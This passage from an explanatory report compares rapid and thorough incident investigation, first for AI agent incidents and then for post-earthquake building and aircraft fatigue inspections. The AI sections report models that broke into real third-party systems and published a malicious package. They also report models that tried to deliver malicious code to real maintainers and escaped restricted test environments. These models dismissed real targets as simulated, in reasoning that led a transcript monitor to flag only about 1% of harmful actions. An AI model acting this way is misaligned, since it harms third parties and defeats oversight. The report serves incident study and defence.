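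The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many, and its filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude. This scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four cases are a limited test of how many such incidents the scan catches. A scan that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time. The scan may also be better at finding incidents like the known ones than unfamiliar kinds. Preparing files for an outside reviewer had led to the discovery of a new serious incident, but this search, the largest, did not.

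### Reading the model's reasoning

Investigators need only the transcript to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions, so they can start at once. In the Mythos 5 incident, the chain of thought treated 72% of the evidence from the model's tools as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% was simulated. It contained clear recognition of a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1%.

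Anthropic's researchers checked whether the evidence was as ambiguous as the transcript alone might suggest. They showed each piece to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. Some of the gap between the copies and the original model may be reasonable, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether the evidence looked real, which nobody had asked the original model.

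But some of the model's arguments were clearly poor. For example, it took the computers' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment, although the year really was 2026. Anthropic had already reported that argument in July, so its assessment changed by September partly because it weighed existing evidence differently.

A model doesn't always write down everything that affects its actions, and what it does write can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which uses another model to review transcripts afterward, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A quick transcript search should therefore include at least one pass in which the reviewer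 can't see the model's explanations.

### Asking the model questions

Investigators can also stop a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By its 250th action this had dropped to about 15%, and by the time it published the package, more than 1,000 actions later, it was close to zero. An investigator who asked at only one point could have got a very different result depending on which point they chose.

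When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When Mythos 5 conceded some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the questions exposed a different mistake. In 89% of its answers it correctly identified the target as a real company, but in 75% it also said it had permission to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded it had none. This suggests that it had never examined its assumption that it had permission. But the follow-up question was leading, and a model may back down from an answer under such a question even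 if the answer was right.

### Replaying the run with different evidence

Investigators can replay a transcript with one detail changed and see whether the model's next actions change, so they don't have to rely on the model's account of itself. At one point in the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic's researchers added signs that the internet connection was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs.

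A plainer statement worked better. When the preceding tool result included one line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

The researchers also tried reminding the model that it could deal only with systems named in its task.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped at once |
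|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An operator who added such a reminder after an incident and tested only the next action would think the repair had nearly solved the problem. In real use, the model might read the reminder at the start of a task that lasts for hours.

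Replays changed Anthropic's view of the other two models as well. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the company was years old barely changed this, because the model's mistake was about permission rather than whether the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data.

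The internal research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be unusual. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might continue indefinitely.

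One of the replays suggested a practical fix. The research model had gone looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When the researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task and told it there would be no penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 already had such a command and tried to use it, but a fault in the harness kept it from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

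Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI replayed the institute's own incident of July 2026, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. They started the replay just before the model submitted the code. The summary the model was working from described real people as if they were simulated, so the researchers replaced those descriptions with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model work for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

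When given about four clarifications and asked separately, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared for it in all 25 replays, which puts the true rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

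These results look worse than Anthropic's, in which one plain sentence always stopped the original plan. Where the information was placed may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest tool result, while the institute put its clarifications in a summary that the model could have read dozens of turns earlier. If the clarifications lost their effect as quickly as Anthropic's reminders did, many of them might have had little influence by the end of a replay.

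It is hard to judge other models by replaying an incident, because the transcript already contains the original model's bad decisions and the model being tested may continue the pattern. At the point Anthropic chose in the Mythos 5 transcript, the newer Claude Opus 5 always declined to take the harmful step, but it almost always took the harmful step in the research model's transcript. Testing Opus 5 on only one of these transcripts would have given a misleading picture of it.

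### Looking for signals inside the model

Anthropic could also examine a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. One of its tools turns activations into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, but for 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Another tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually precede a particular word. Signals associated with words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

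This might mean that the model had doubts that it did not write down, but the evidence is weak because the descriptions can be wrong and single words reveal little about what a model is doing. In another experiment, researchers examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 claimed that its actions were harmless. The tool described 103 of them, about 4%, as making excuses. But those answers were arguments for carrying on, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic didn't treat these results as decisive, and its main conclusions don't depend on them.

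### Rebuilding the situation

Investigators can avoid inherited decisions by building a similar situation and starting a new run. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. The institute built 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts had failed, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the task.

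| Model | Any severely harmful act, Anthropic | Attempted delivery of malicious code, UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was far worse than the other models here, but they disagree widely about how dangerous the newer models are, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including the use of a fake identity. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behavior, so its figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The institute's figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of that model's runs ran out of context before they were due to end. An operator should therefore use such percentages to compare models within one set of tests, not to predict how often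 an incident will happen.

Neither set of tests can fully establish that the newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulation, every model that did severe harm had written that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake. This was true, so it is difficult to tell how the model would act elsewhere. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered this much more often, and may have behaved better because they recognized the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs but wrote in 89% that its tool results were fabricated, so its result is also hard to interpret.

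The institute also examined why models held back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in 500 runs, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was that practical obstacles would make the attack fail, not that the attack was wrong, so it might behave differently if the attack were easier. Claude Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A quick check that counted only attacks would miss this difference.

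Anthropic found similar behavior outside cybersecurity. When ordinary programming tasks could not be completed within a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get outside it in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5, none for Mythos 5.1, and 70% for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also says in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only cybersecurity exercises, so their figures can't show whether the failures occur elsewhere.

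### Searching for the cause in training

Anthropic had its models' training records, so it could go further than an outside investigator and look for training tasks that might have rewarded biased reasoning. Mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. If training had directly encouraged this, the share should have risen over time, but in every model it stayed level or fell.

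The company also searched for episodes in which Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of the total and occurred mostly in computer-use tasks, some of which were flawed because the intended solution was unavailable. The websites used in training were in fact simulated, and the model may have learned to assume the same whenever it was unsure.

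Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks with a real obstacle, where the model earned a reward only for accepting that it had failed. It left these tasks out of a second version, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found this version much easier to use, so Anthropic released it. Cumulative degradation can begin this way, with a loss that looks too small to outweigh a clear benefit.

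Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, with five runs each. It suggests that the training helps, but doesn't prove that leaving it out caused the incident. The company found no single root cause and could not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models.

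### Investigators from outside the company

A developer has an interest in how its own investigation turns out. Anthropic's September conclusions were harsher than its July ones, which makes them more credible, but the company still chose the experiments and the questions. In October, the institute independently reached a similar conclusion about its own incident, describing Mythos 5's behavior as motivated reasoning.

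Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether a software maintainer was simulated. In one, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI programming assistant, which many human programmers use. All the invalid arguments they observed favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspected that training had favored reasoning that lets a model complete its task, but they lacked the training records needed to test this.

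Anthropic published its own assessment of the institute's incident on the same day, 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The two organizations shared findings and let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts, so their work was not completely separate.

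Anthropic's agreement with METR set an initial period of eight weeks, which could be extended, and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The institute is also giving METR its transcripts for a further review. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, published by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigation examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

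### Where the quick review did better

Anthropic contacted the three affected organizations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. If Anthropic had waited until it understood the models' behavior, those two might have gone six more weeks without knowing that someone had their data or passwords. The quick search missed a case from January, so Anthropic could not warn the organization affected until after August.

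The most urgent repair, cutting the tests off from the internet, didn't depend on knowing why the models had acted as they did. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and the July review was enough to establish that. The company also made other changes before finishing its full assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes it had made over the previous month.

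More extensive testing can also miss faults. Anthropic had audited its models' alignment before release, but had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the permitted systems. Running its existing tests thousands more times might have left the same gap. Anthropic has since added exercises of this kind, but expects that other gaps remain.

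More time does not prevent ordinary mistakes. In July, Anthropic said the malicious package had been online for roughly an hour. The September assessment first gave the time as about 90 minutes, and Anthropic corrected this the next day to less than an hour.

### Time, access and cost

| | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, September | UK AISI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to publication | 7 days after the review began | 48 days after the review began | 87 days after the first alert |
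| Main material | 141,006 runs | 481 million transcripts, and close study of three incidents | Close study of one incident, and more than 5,500 simulated runs |
| Access used | Transcripts | Transcripts, models, activations and training records | Transcripts and models, with their full reasoning |
| Main result | Three incidents and an open internet connection | A fourth incident, biased reasoning and recklessness | Similar behavior in several companies' models |

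A full re-evaluation takes considerable labor and computing. The September assessment had 22 named authors and the institute's report had six. Most of the institute's simulated runs could last up to about 200 turns, with a second model simulating the outside world. Reviewing transcripts is also expensive. At a hypothetical one cent per transcript, having a model read the 9.2 million left after filtering would cost $92,000, and reading all 481 million would cost $4.8 million.

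Much of the deeper investigation would take less work for a smaller operator, because it would have far fewer transcripts and a narrower question. The furniture shop might need a few days to replay its double refund from several points, move the new instruction further back in the conversation, and build twenty similar orders from scratch. But it can't examine the model's activations or training, and its provider may return only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the replays suggest that the fault is in the model, the shop can restrict what the agent can do, but only the provider can look for the cause.

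## Rapid inspection of buildings after earthquakes

After a strong earthquake, a city may have thousands of buildings to check and only a few dozen engineers, while people want to go back inside before the aftershocks have stopped. In 1989 the Applied Technology Council, an engineering organization in California, finished ATC-20, a written procedure for rapid checks that helps inspectors decide on the spot whether people can keep using a building. Two weeks later the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay Area, and inspectors used the procedure immediately (Lizundia, Hortacsu and Gallagher, 2017, *Improvements in Postearthquake Building Safety Evaluations*). New Zealand, Nepal and Bhutan have since adapted it.

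### Three levels of evaluation

| Evaluation | Who does it | Time per building | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Building inspectors, engineers, architects and disaster workers | 10 to 30 minutes | Visible damage, usually from outside |
| Detailed | Structural engineers | 1 to 4 hours | Visible damage inside and out, and how the structure carries its loads |
| Engineering | Consultants whom the owner hires | A day to a week or more | All available records and the whole building, with calculations if necessary |

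ATC-20 gives little guidance on how to do the engineering evaluation. The time in the table comes from New Zealand's version of the procedure. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *Final Report Volume 7 Roles and Responsibilities* describes that version, as part of a public inquiry into the earthquakes that struck Christchurch in 2010 and 2011. New Zealand calls the first two levels Level 1 and Level 2. A Level 2 team may consult drawings if available, but is not expected to do calculations.

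In a rapid evaluation, inspectors look for a few obvious dangers. The Applied Technology Council's *ATC-20 Rapid Evaluation Safety Assessment Form* lists five:

- collapse, partial collapse, or a building that has come off its foundation
- a leaning building or story
- walls pushed out of square, or other structural damage
- a chimney, parapet or other object that might fall
- moving or cracked ground

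The inspector grades each condition as minor or absent, moderate, or severe, then chooses a placard. A severe condition that endangers the whole building justifies a red placard, marked UNSAFE. Severe damage in one place, or moderate damage overall, may justify a yellow placard, marked RESTRICTED USE, on which the inspector writes the limits on entry. Otherwise the building gets a green placard, marked INSPECTED. The inspector can also recommend a detailed evaluation, whatever the color.

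For a detailed evaluation, the engineer works through a longer list. The Applied Technology Council's *ATC-20 Detailed Evaluation Safety Assessment Form* has separate lines for foundations, columns, floors, walls, joints between precast parts, stairs, elevators, ceilings, gas and electricity. The engineer can change the earlier placard or recommend an engineering evaluation. But the engineer is still looking for visible damage. Apart from the type of construction, neither form has a place to record how well the building could have resisted an earthquake before it was damaged.

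According to Lizundia and colleagues, a green placard means only that a building is as safe as it was before the earthquake. It does not guarantee how the building will perform in the next one. A badly designed building that comes through with a few cracks should therefore get a green placard, even though it is still badly designed. The public tends to take "inspected" to mean that the building is safe.

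### The Canterbury Television building

The Canterbury Television (CTV) building in Christchurch had six stories and a reinforced concrete frame. Its tenants included a television station, a school and a counseling service. On 4 September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck about 40 kilometers west of the city. The shaking in the city center was close to what engineers would have planned for in a new building. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *From the September earthquake to the February earthquake* describes the checks on the building over the next five months.

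| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2010 | Level 1, from outside | Damage "None", green placard |
| 7 September | Three council officials, inside and out | Green placard confirmed |
| 29 September | An engineer, about four hours | Minor structural damage, no sign of structural failure |
| 19 October | The same engineer, after an aftershock | Two cracks possibly slightly larger |
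| 27 December | Level 1, after the aftershock of 26 December | Green placard |
| 27 December | Search-and-rescue staff, from outside | One broken window, damage of 0–1% |

The check on 7 September broke the rules because a Level 2 assessment required an engineer, and every available engineer was already out. The three officials knew this. They looked at the parts of the building they could get into, saw nothing alarming, and told the man they took to be the building manager to hire an engineer urgently. But they also confirmed the green placard, and their form didn't record their advice or the fact that no engineer was present. Within an hour, the manager of the television station had emailed his staff that "3 engineers" had found the building in good condition.

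The Commission concluded that the officials should not have confirmed the green placard, and blamed poor training and unclear instructions. It also accepted that an engineer might well have left it in place. One of the officials later said they should probably have used a yellow placard, which would have restricted access until somebody dealt with the problem. The law did not require the owner to act on a green placard, although the placard's wording encouraged a detailed assessment as soon as possible.

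The acting building manager hired David Coatsworth, an engineer with 40 years' experience. He took 109 photographs, looked at every column, and examined about 70 of the 120 joints between beams and columns. Most of the cracks he measured in the main concrete walls were less than 0.2 millimeters wide, and the widest were 0.35 millimeters. Staff at the school told him about a hump in their floor, where pens rolled off the reception desk. Floors of that type often sag between their beams, and he thought earthquake damage would have caused a larger sag. He discussed his findings with specialists before he reported. The Commission called his inspection the most thorough of those it considered.

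Coatsworth had asked for the structural drawings. The council's files were in disarray after the earthquake, and the manager heard that it might take eight weeks to get the drawings, so Coatsworth went ahead without them. The council found the file soon after he submitted his report. The manager saw the drawings but did not tell Coatsworth, assuming he no longer needed them. Coatsworth had also wanted to see behind a wall lining, but no one removed it because that would have meant moving equipment the television studio needed.

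The aftershock of 26 December had a magnitude of only 4.7, but it struck almost directly under the city center. The search-and-rescue staff who surveyed buildings the next day had instructions not to worry about whether damage looked old or new, so their survey could not have revealed that a building was slowly getting worse. The building manager phoned Coatsworth's firm, found it closed for the holidays, and did not try again. A manager at the counseling service saw cracks in a column on the top floor and asked the council on 5 January for an inspection, but withdrew the request two days later after talking to the building manager. In February an engineer who specialized in concrete repair visited three times, found the cracks unremarkable, and wrote a quote for repairing them dated 22 February 2011.

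At 12:51 that afternoon, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck about six kilometers from the city center. The building collapsed within moments, killing 115 people.

### A weak design or hidden damage

A well-designed concrete frame is ductile, meaning that its steel stretches and its concrete cracks visibly long before it gives way. The CTV building had a latent fault because its columns and joints lacked the reinforcement needed for this, so they could fail with almost no warning. The floors were also inadequately connected to the main group of walls meant to steady the building against sideways shaking. The Commission attributed the collapse largely to the design. In a later analysis, *Collapse of the Canterbury Television (CTV) Building*, Fenwick, one of the commissioners, and Bradley, a structural engineer, found that the failure most likely began in the columns at the south-west corner,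 though several other parts could have contributed.

The drawings might have exposed this fault, but a longer search for cracks would not have. Coatsworth accepted that he would probably have noticed the poor floor connections if he had seen the drawings, and that he might then have chosen a different kind of inspection. Brian Kehoe, a Californian engineer who gave evidence on Coatsworth's behalf, agreed that the drawings showed the problem but doubted that they would have changed his opinion. Spotting the lack of ductile reinforcement would also have taken close study of the drawings.

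It is much less certain that earlier shaking had weakened the building. Nigel Priestley, an expert on concrete structures, told the Commission that the steel mesh in a floor could have snapped at a crack only two millimeters wide, which the floor covering might have hidden. Cracks in a column can also close under the weight above them once the shaking stops. In computer analyses of the September earthquake, the floors came away from the walls when the analysis used the ground motion recorded at one station in the city, but not when it used the record from another. Another expert, John Mander, argued that the visible and hidden damage together would have justified a red placard.

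The Commission thought the building probably had no significant hidden damage when Coatsworth inspected it, though it could not rule this out. It had somewhat stronger evidence of new damage in December. A repair contractor's photograph from February shows cracking around the top-floor column that does not appear in one from September. This damage may have made the building more flexible, which would fit occupants' reports that it moved more than before. Even so, the Commission doubted that an engineer called back in January would have recognized the danger from this damage alone. It also thought the demolition next door was unlikely to have damaged the CTV building, although the work shook it enough to frighten people inside.

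Brittle parts can make small amounts of damage much more dangerous. The engineers David Brunsdon and John Hare illustrated this for the Commission with two hypothetical buildings. The first has less than a third of the strength required of a new building, but it is ductile and keeps its strength through a series of aftershocks. The second starts above a third but has a brittle weak point, and aftershocks far smaller than the first earthquake can bring it below a third. If strength were measured only once, after the first earthquake, the second building would wrongly look safer. The Commission concluded that finding a critical weakness matters more than calculating how much sideways force a building can resist.

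### The size of the next earthquake

Inspectors had assumed that a building without significant damage could withstand an aftershock one magnitude smaller than the main earthquake. Good research supported this assumption. In a large project for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), engineers simulated buildings in a smaller earthquake followed by a larger one. Many swayed about as far in the larger earthquake as they would have without the earlier damage. The damage from the first earthquake would have occurred early in the second one anyway, so it made little difference in the end. This was particularly true of buildings that had lost little strength in the first earthquake, but brittle buildings may not meet that condition.

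The rule also relied on magnitude, which measures an earthquake at its source rather than the shaking at a particular building. The February earthquake was 0.9 magnitude units smaller than September's, roughly what the rule allowed for, but it was shallow and far closer to the city center, so the ground there shook much harder. The Commission wanted inspectors to keep using the rule, because aftershocks as large as those in Christchurch are unusual, but it recommended more caution when the first earthquake occurs on a nearby fault or when a later one might occur closer to the city.

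### Fractured welds after Northridge

Steel buildings had shown the limits of visual inspection 17 years earlier. Before the Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, engineers had regarded welded steel frames as among the safest structures, because they expected the beams to bend without breaking. Afterwards they found fractured welds where beams met columns, often in buildings with little other damage. Fireproofing, ceilings and wall finishes covered the joints, so an inspector could have walked through every floor without seeing a fracture. None of these buildings collapsed, but they were less able to withstand another earthquake than they looked.

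FEMA 352, published by FEMA in 2000, gives guidance for such buildings. It recommends that engineers uncover and inspect either all of these joints or a sample from across the building, and then inspect more joints near any with serious damage. Lizundia and colleagues list this as taking days, compared with hours for ATC-20's detailed evaluation.

Sample size matters here as much as in software testing. Suppose a building has 200 welded joints, of which 10 have fractured. If engineers choose 20 joints at random, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one fracture. They would need to open 51 joints, about a quarter of the total, to raise the chance to 95%. Engineers can improve these odds by choosing the joints that probably carried the greatest loads, if they understand the building correctly. At Northridge, engineers had just discovered that they misunderstood how steel joints behave,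 which is a reason to choose at least some joints at random.

### How accurate the placards are

Inspectors vary a good deal in the placards they choose for the same damage, because the criteria depend almost entirely on engineering judgment. The Commission cites research by Saito and Thakur, who found that moderate damage is harder to assess than severe or very light damage. This makes the yellow placard the most troublesome. After the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, some buildings had conflicting placards, and others had yellow or red placards that allowed more or less access than intended under ATC-20.

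Rapid assessments also err in both directions. International studies suggest that they tend to be too cautious, and several people told the Commission that this was true of the poorer ones in Christchurch. But the Commission found that engineers had treated some buildings of unreinforced brick, block or stone too leniently. Buildings of this kind killed nearly all of the 42 people who died in or near buildings other than the two large office blocks that collapsed. In the hills south of the city, structural engineers gave green placards to houses that were sound but stood below dangerous cliffs, and geotechnical engineers, who specialize in soil and rock, had to reassess them.

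None of this gives a sensitivity or a specificity, and reliable figures are difficult to obtain. Comparing rapid placards with later detailed evaluations can give a misleading error rate, because engineers don't choose buildings for a second look at random. Suppose inspectors give green placards to 1,000 buildings and recommend a closer look at 100 of them, and engineers find serious damage in 20 of the 100. The error rate is 20% among the buildings that inspectors had doubts about. It is only 2% overall if the other 900 are all sound, but nobody has checked those. To measure the rate properly, a city would have to send engineers to a random sample of buildings with green placards when it already has too few engineers for the buildings people are worried about.

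A detailed evaluation is also an imperfect standard. The CTV building passed one, so a study that used Coatsworth's inspection to judge the placard of 5 September would have counted that placard as correct. The placard may have been correct by its own definition, since the building was perhaps no weaker than before the earthquake. But it was a false clear for the people working inside, who wanted to know whether the building would survive another earthquake. A published error rate is of little use unless readers know which of these questions the researchers were asking.

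### Changes since 2011

New Zealand changed its placards in 2014. The green placard became white, and its title changed from INSPECTED to CAN BE USED. The red placard's title changed from UNSAFE to ENTRY PROHIBITED. The placards also carry more warnings. The Commission had favored white because people associate green with safety. The white placard's new title is less clearly an improvement, because someone who took "inspected" to mean "safe" may well read "can be used" the same way. Lizundia and colleagues report that many people have concerns about the changes.

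The Commission recommended that engineers whom owners hire after the emergency review the structural drawings of any multistory building, if they can get them. A better placard would not have made anyone look at the CTV building's drawings. In San Francisco, owners can have this work done before an earthquake. Under the city's Building Occupancy Resumption Program, they hire engineers to prepare an inspection plan, which the city approves. When an earthquake happens, the engineers already know the building's weak points and what it looked like undamaged. The program only helps owners who have signed up and paid for the plan.

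Christchurch officials also used a set of representative "indicator buildings" to decide when to repeat inspections. Inspectors rechecked these after each significant aftershock and returned to similar buildings only if they found new damage. The method saves a lot of work, but it depends on how well the indicator buildings represent the rest. A building with an unusual hidden weakness, like the CTV building, might not resemble any of them.

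Staffing was another weak point. The council did not declare a state of emergency after the December 2010 aftershock, so volunteer engineers had no legal protection if they made a mistake, and some withdrew. The Commission recommended that this protection apply whenever engineers carry out these inspections, and supported a plan for a permanent core team of trained evaluators. In the United States, volunteers can take a four- to six-hour course in rapid evaluation, but as of 2017 there was no equivalent for the more difficult detailed evaluation.

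### Why engineers still defend rapid inspection

The strongest reason for rapid inspection is the number of buildings. After the earthquake of February 2011, inspectors made more than 72,000 building evaluations in ten days. About 350 engineers took part in the rapid assessments during the national emergency. If each evaluation had taken one engineer a day, the work would have taken more than 200 days, and a full engineering evaluation often takes longer than that. Meanwhile, people would have lived and worked in unchecked buildings, or the city would have had to keep everyone out of them.

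Mander proposed something close to the second option, arguing that the CTV building should have received a red placard without inspection because the September shaking had reached the level used in its design. Kehoe answered that buildings are usually stronger than their designers assumed, and that inspectors would need to know the design level of every building they visited. He knew of no place that used such a rule. The rule would have closed many sound buildings along with the CTV building.

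Rapid inspection is good at finding the dangers on its short list. A leaning wall or loose parapet can kill someone in the next small aftershock, and an inspector can see it in minutes and close off the street. Rapid inspection also helps a city decide where to send its few engineers. In September 2010, Christchurch prioritized Level 2 assessments of green-placard buildings that inspectors had marked for a closer look over assessments of buildings with yellow or red placards. People were still using the green-placard buildings but had already left the others.

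The Commission found no workable alternative to the system and judged it appropriate, but identified a "significant gap" in what happened to buildings with green placards. Buildings with red or yellow placards needed further work or evaluation before they could return to full use, while a green placard could remain the only basis for using a building long after the emergency had ended. The Commission concluded that looking for damage is necessary in a rapid assessment, but cannot be the only basis for deciding whether people should occupy a building like this one in the long term.

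## Inspection of aircraft and nuclear plants after an overload

Airlines and nuclear plant operators also have to decide whether equipment is fit to use after an overload, meaning a load greater than it normally carries. They usually know much more than an inspector posting a placard on a damaged building, because they have design records and often measurements of the load. They can use these to estimate damage that nobody has seen.

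### Adding up fatigue damage

Metal can break under a load that it has already carried thousands of times. Each repetition does a little damage, called fatigue, which eventually starts a crack and makes it grow. In 1945 M. A. Miner, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, published a simple way to add up the damage:

damage = Σ *n*ᵢ ÷ *N*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of times a part has carried load level *i*, and *N*ᵢ is the number of times it could carry that load before breaking. The part should fail when the sum reaches 1.

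Suppose a landing-gear part would last for 100,000 normal landings or 500 hard ones. After 40,000 normal landings and 50 hard ones, it has used up 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5, of its life. Each hard landing has used up as much of that life as 200 normal ones, even if mechanics found nothing wrong afterwards.

The sum is only a rough guide. Parts in tests have failed at sums well below 1 and above 2, partly because the sum ignores the order of the loads. A heavy load early on can start a crack that lighter loads then extend, so the part fails sooner than predicted. But if the part is already cracked, a single heavy pull can stretch the metal at the crack's tip, and the surrounding metal then squeezes the tip and slows the crack for a while. The sum also leaves out corrosion. Engineers allow for these errors by retiring such parts long before the sum reaches 1, so they discard many sound ones.

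### How fast a crack grows

For most of an airliner's structure, engineers instead assume that cracks will occur and calculate how long they take to become dangerous. They use the Paris law, named after the engineer Paul Paris, who published it with Fazil Erdogan in 1963:

growth per cycle = *C* × (Δ*K*)ᵐ, where Δ*K* = *Y* × Δσ × √(π*a*)

The crack's length is *a*, and Δσ is the change in stress during each cycle, such as pressurizing the cabin once per flight. *Y* depends on the shape of the part and the crack, while *C* and *m* come from tests on the metal. For aluminum, *m* is often between 3 and 4. If *m* is 4 and *Y* stays constant, growth per flight is proportional to *a*², and the time a crack takes to grow from *a*₁ to *a*₂ is

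flights = (1/*a*₁ − 1/*a*₂) ÷ *k*

where *k* combines the constants. With lengths in millimeters and *k* at 0.00004, a crack that starts at 0.77 millimeters reaches 2 millimeters after 20,000 flights and 50 millimeters after 32,000. Growing from 2 to 4 millimeters takes 6,250 flights, but growing from 4 to 8 takes only half as many. The furniture shop's agent lost about the same amount with every edit, whereas a crack speeds up, so slow growth in the past is poor evidence that it will stay slow.

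The result is also very sensitive to stress. If the stress is 10% higher than engineers assumed, the crack grows 46% faster. The law works best for cracks of moderate length, and very short ones can grow faster than it predicts.

### Choosing how often to inspect

Suppose inspectors can reliably find the crack in this example once it is 2 millimeters long, and the part may break when the crack reaches 50 millimeters. The crack reaches the first length at 20,000 flights and the second at 32,000, which leaves 12,000 flights to find it. Inspections every 6,000 flights guarantee two chances. If the schedule starts when the aircraft is new, these inspections come at 24,000 and 30,000 flights, when the crack is about 3 and 10 millimeters long. If higher stress shortens the period to 8,200 flights, the same schedule guarantees only one chance.

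Inspectors can still miss a detectable crack. A probability-of-detection curve gives the chance of finding a crack of each size, and a common form is

chance of detection = 1 ÷ [1 + (*a*₅₀ ÷ *a*)ᵇ]

where *a*₅₀ is the length that inspectors find half the time and *b* controls how steeply the chance rises with length. Engineers estimate the curve by giving inspectors parts with cracks of known sizes. They often call a crack detectable if a trial shows, with 95% confidence, that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks that size. Finding 29 out of 29 is enough, by the same calculation that gave 29 trials for a 10% fault in an AI system.

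Two independent inspections that each find the crack 90% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time. If each finds it only 50% of the time, both will miss it 25% of the time. Detection rates could easily be that low in a dim hangar, where a tired inspector is looking at thousands of rivets and almost all are sound. To get back to a 1% risk, the airline would need seven inspections during the 12,000 flights, or one about every 1,700 flights.

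These figures assume that the inspections are independent. If 5% of cracks are under repair patches where the inspection method can't find them, repeating the inspection will never reduce the share missed below 5%. The airline would have to remove the patches or use another method, such as eddy-current testing, which detects cracks by how they disturb electric currents in the metal.

### Hard landings and hidden impact damage

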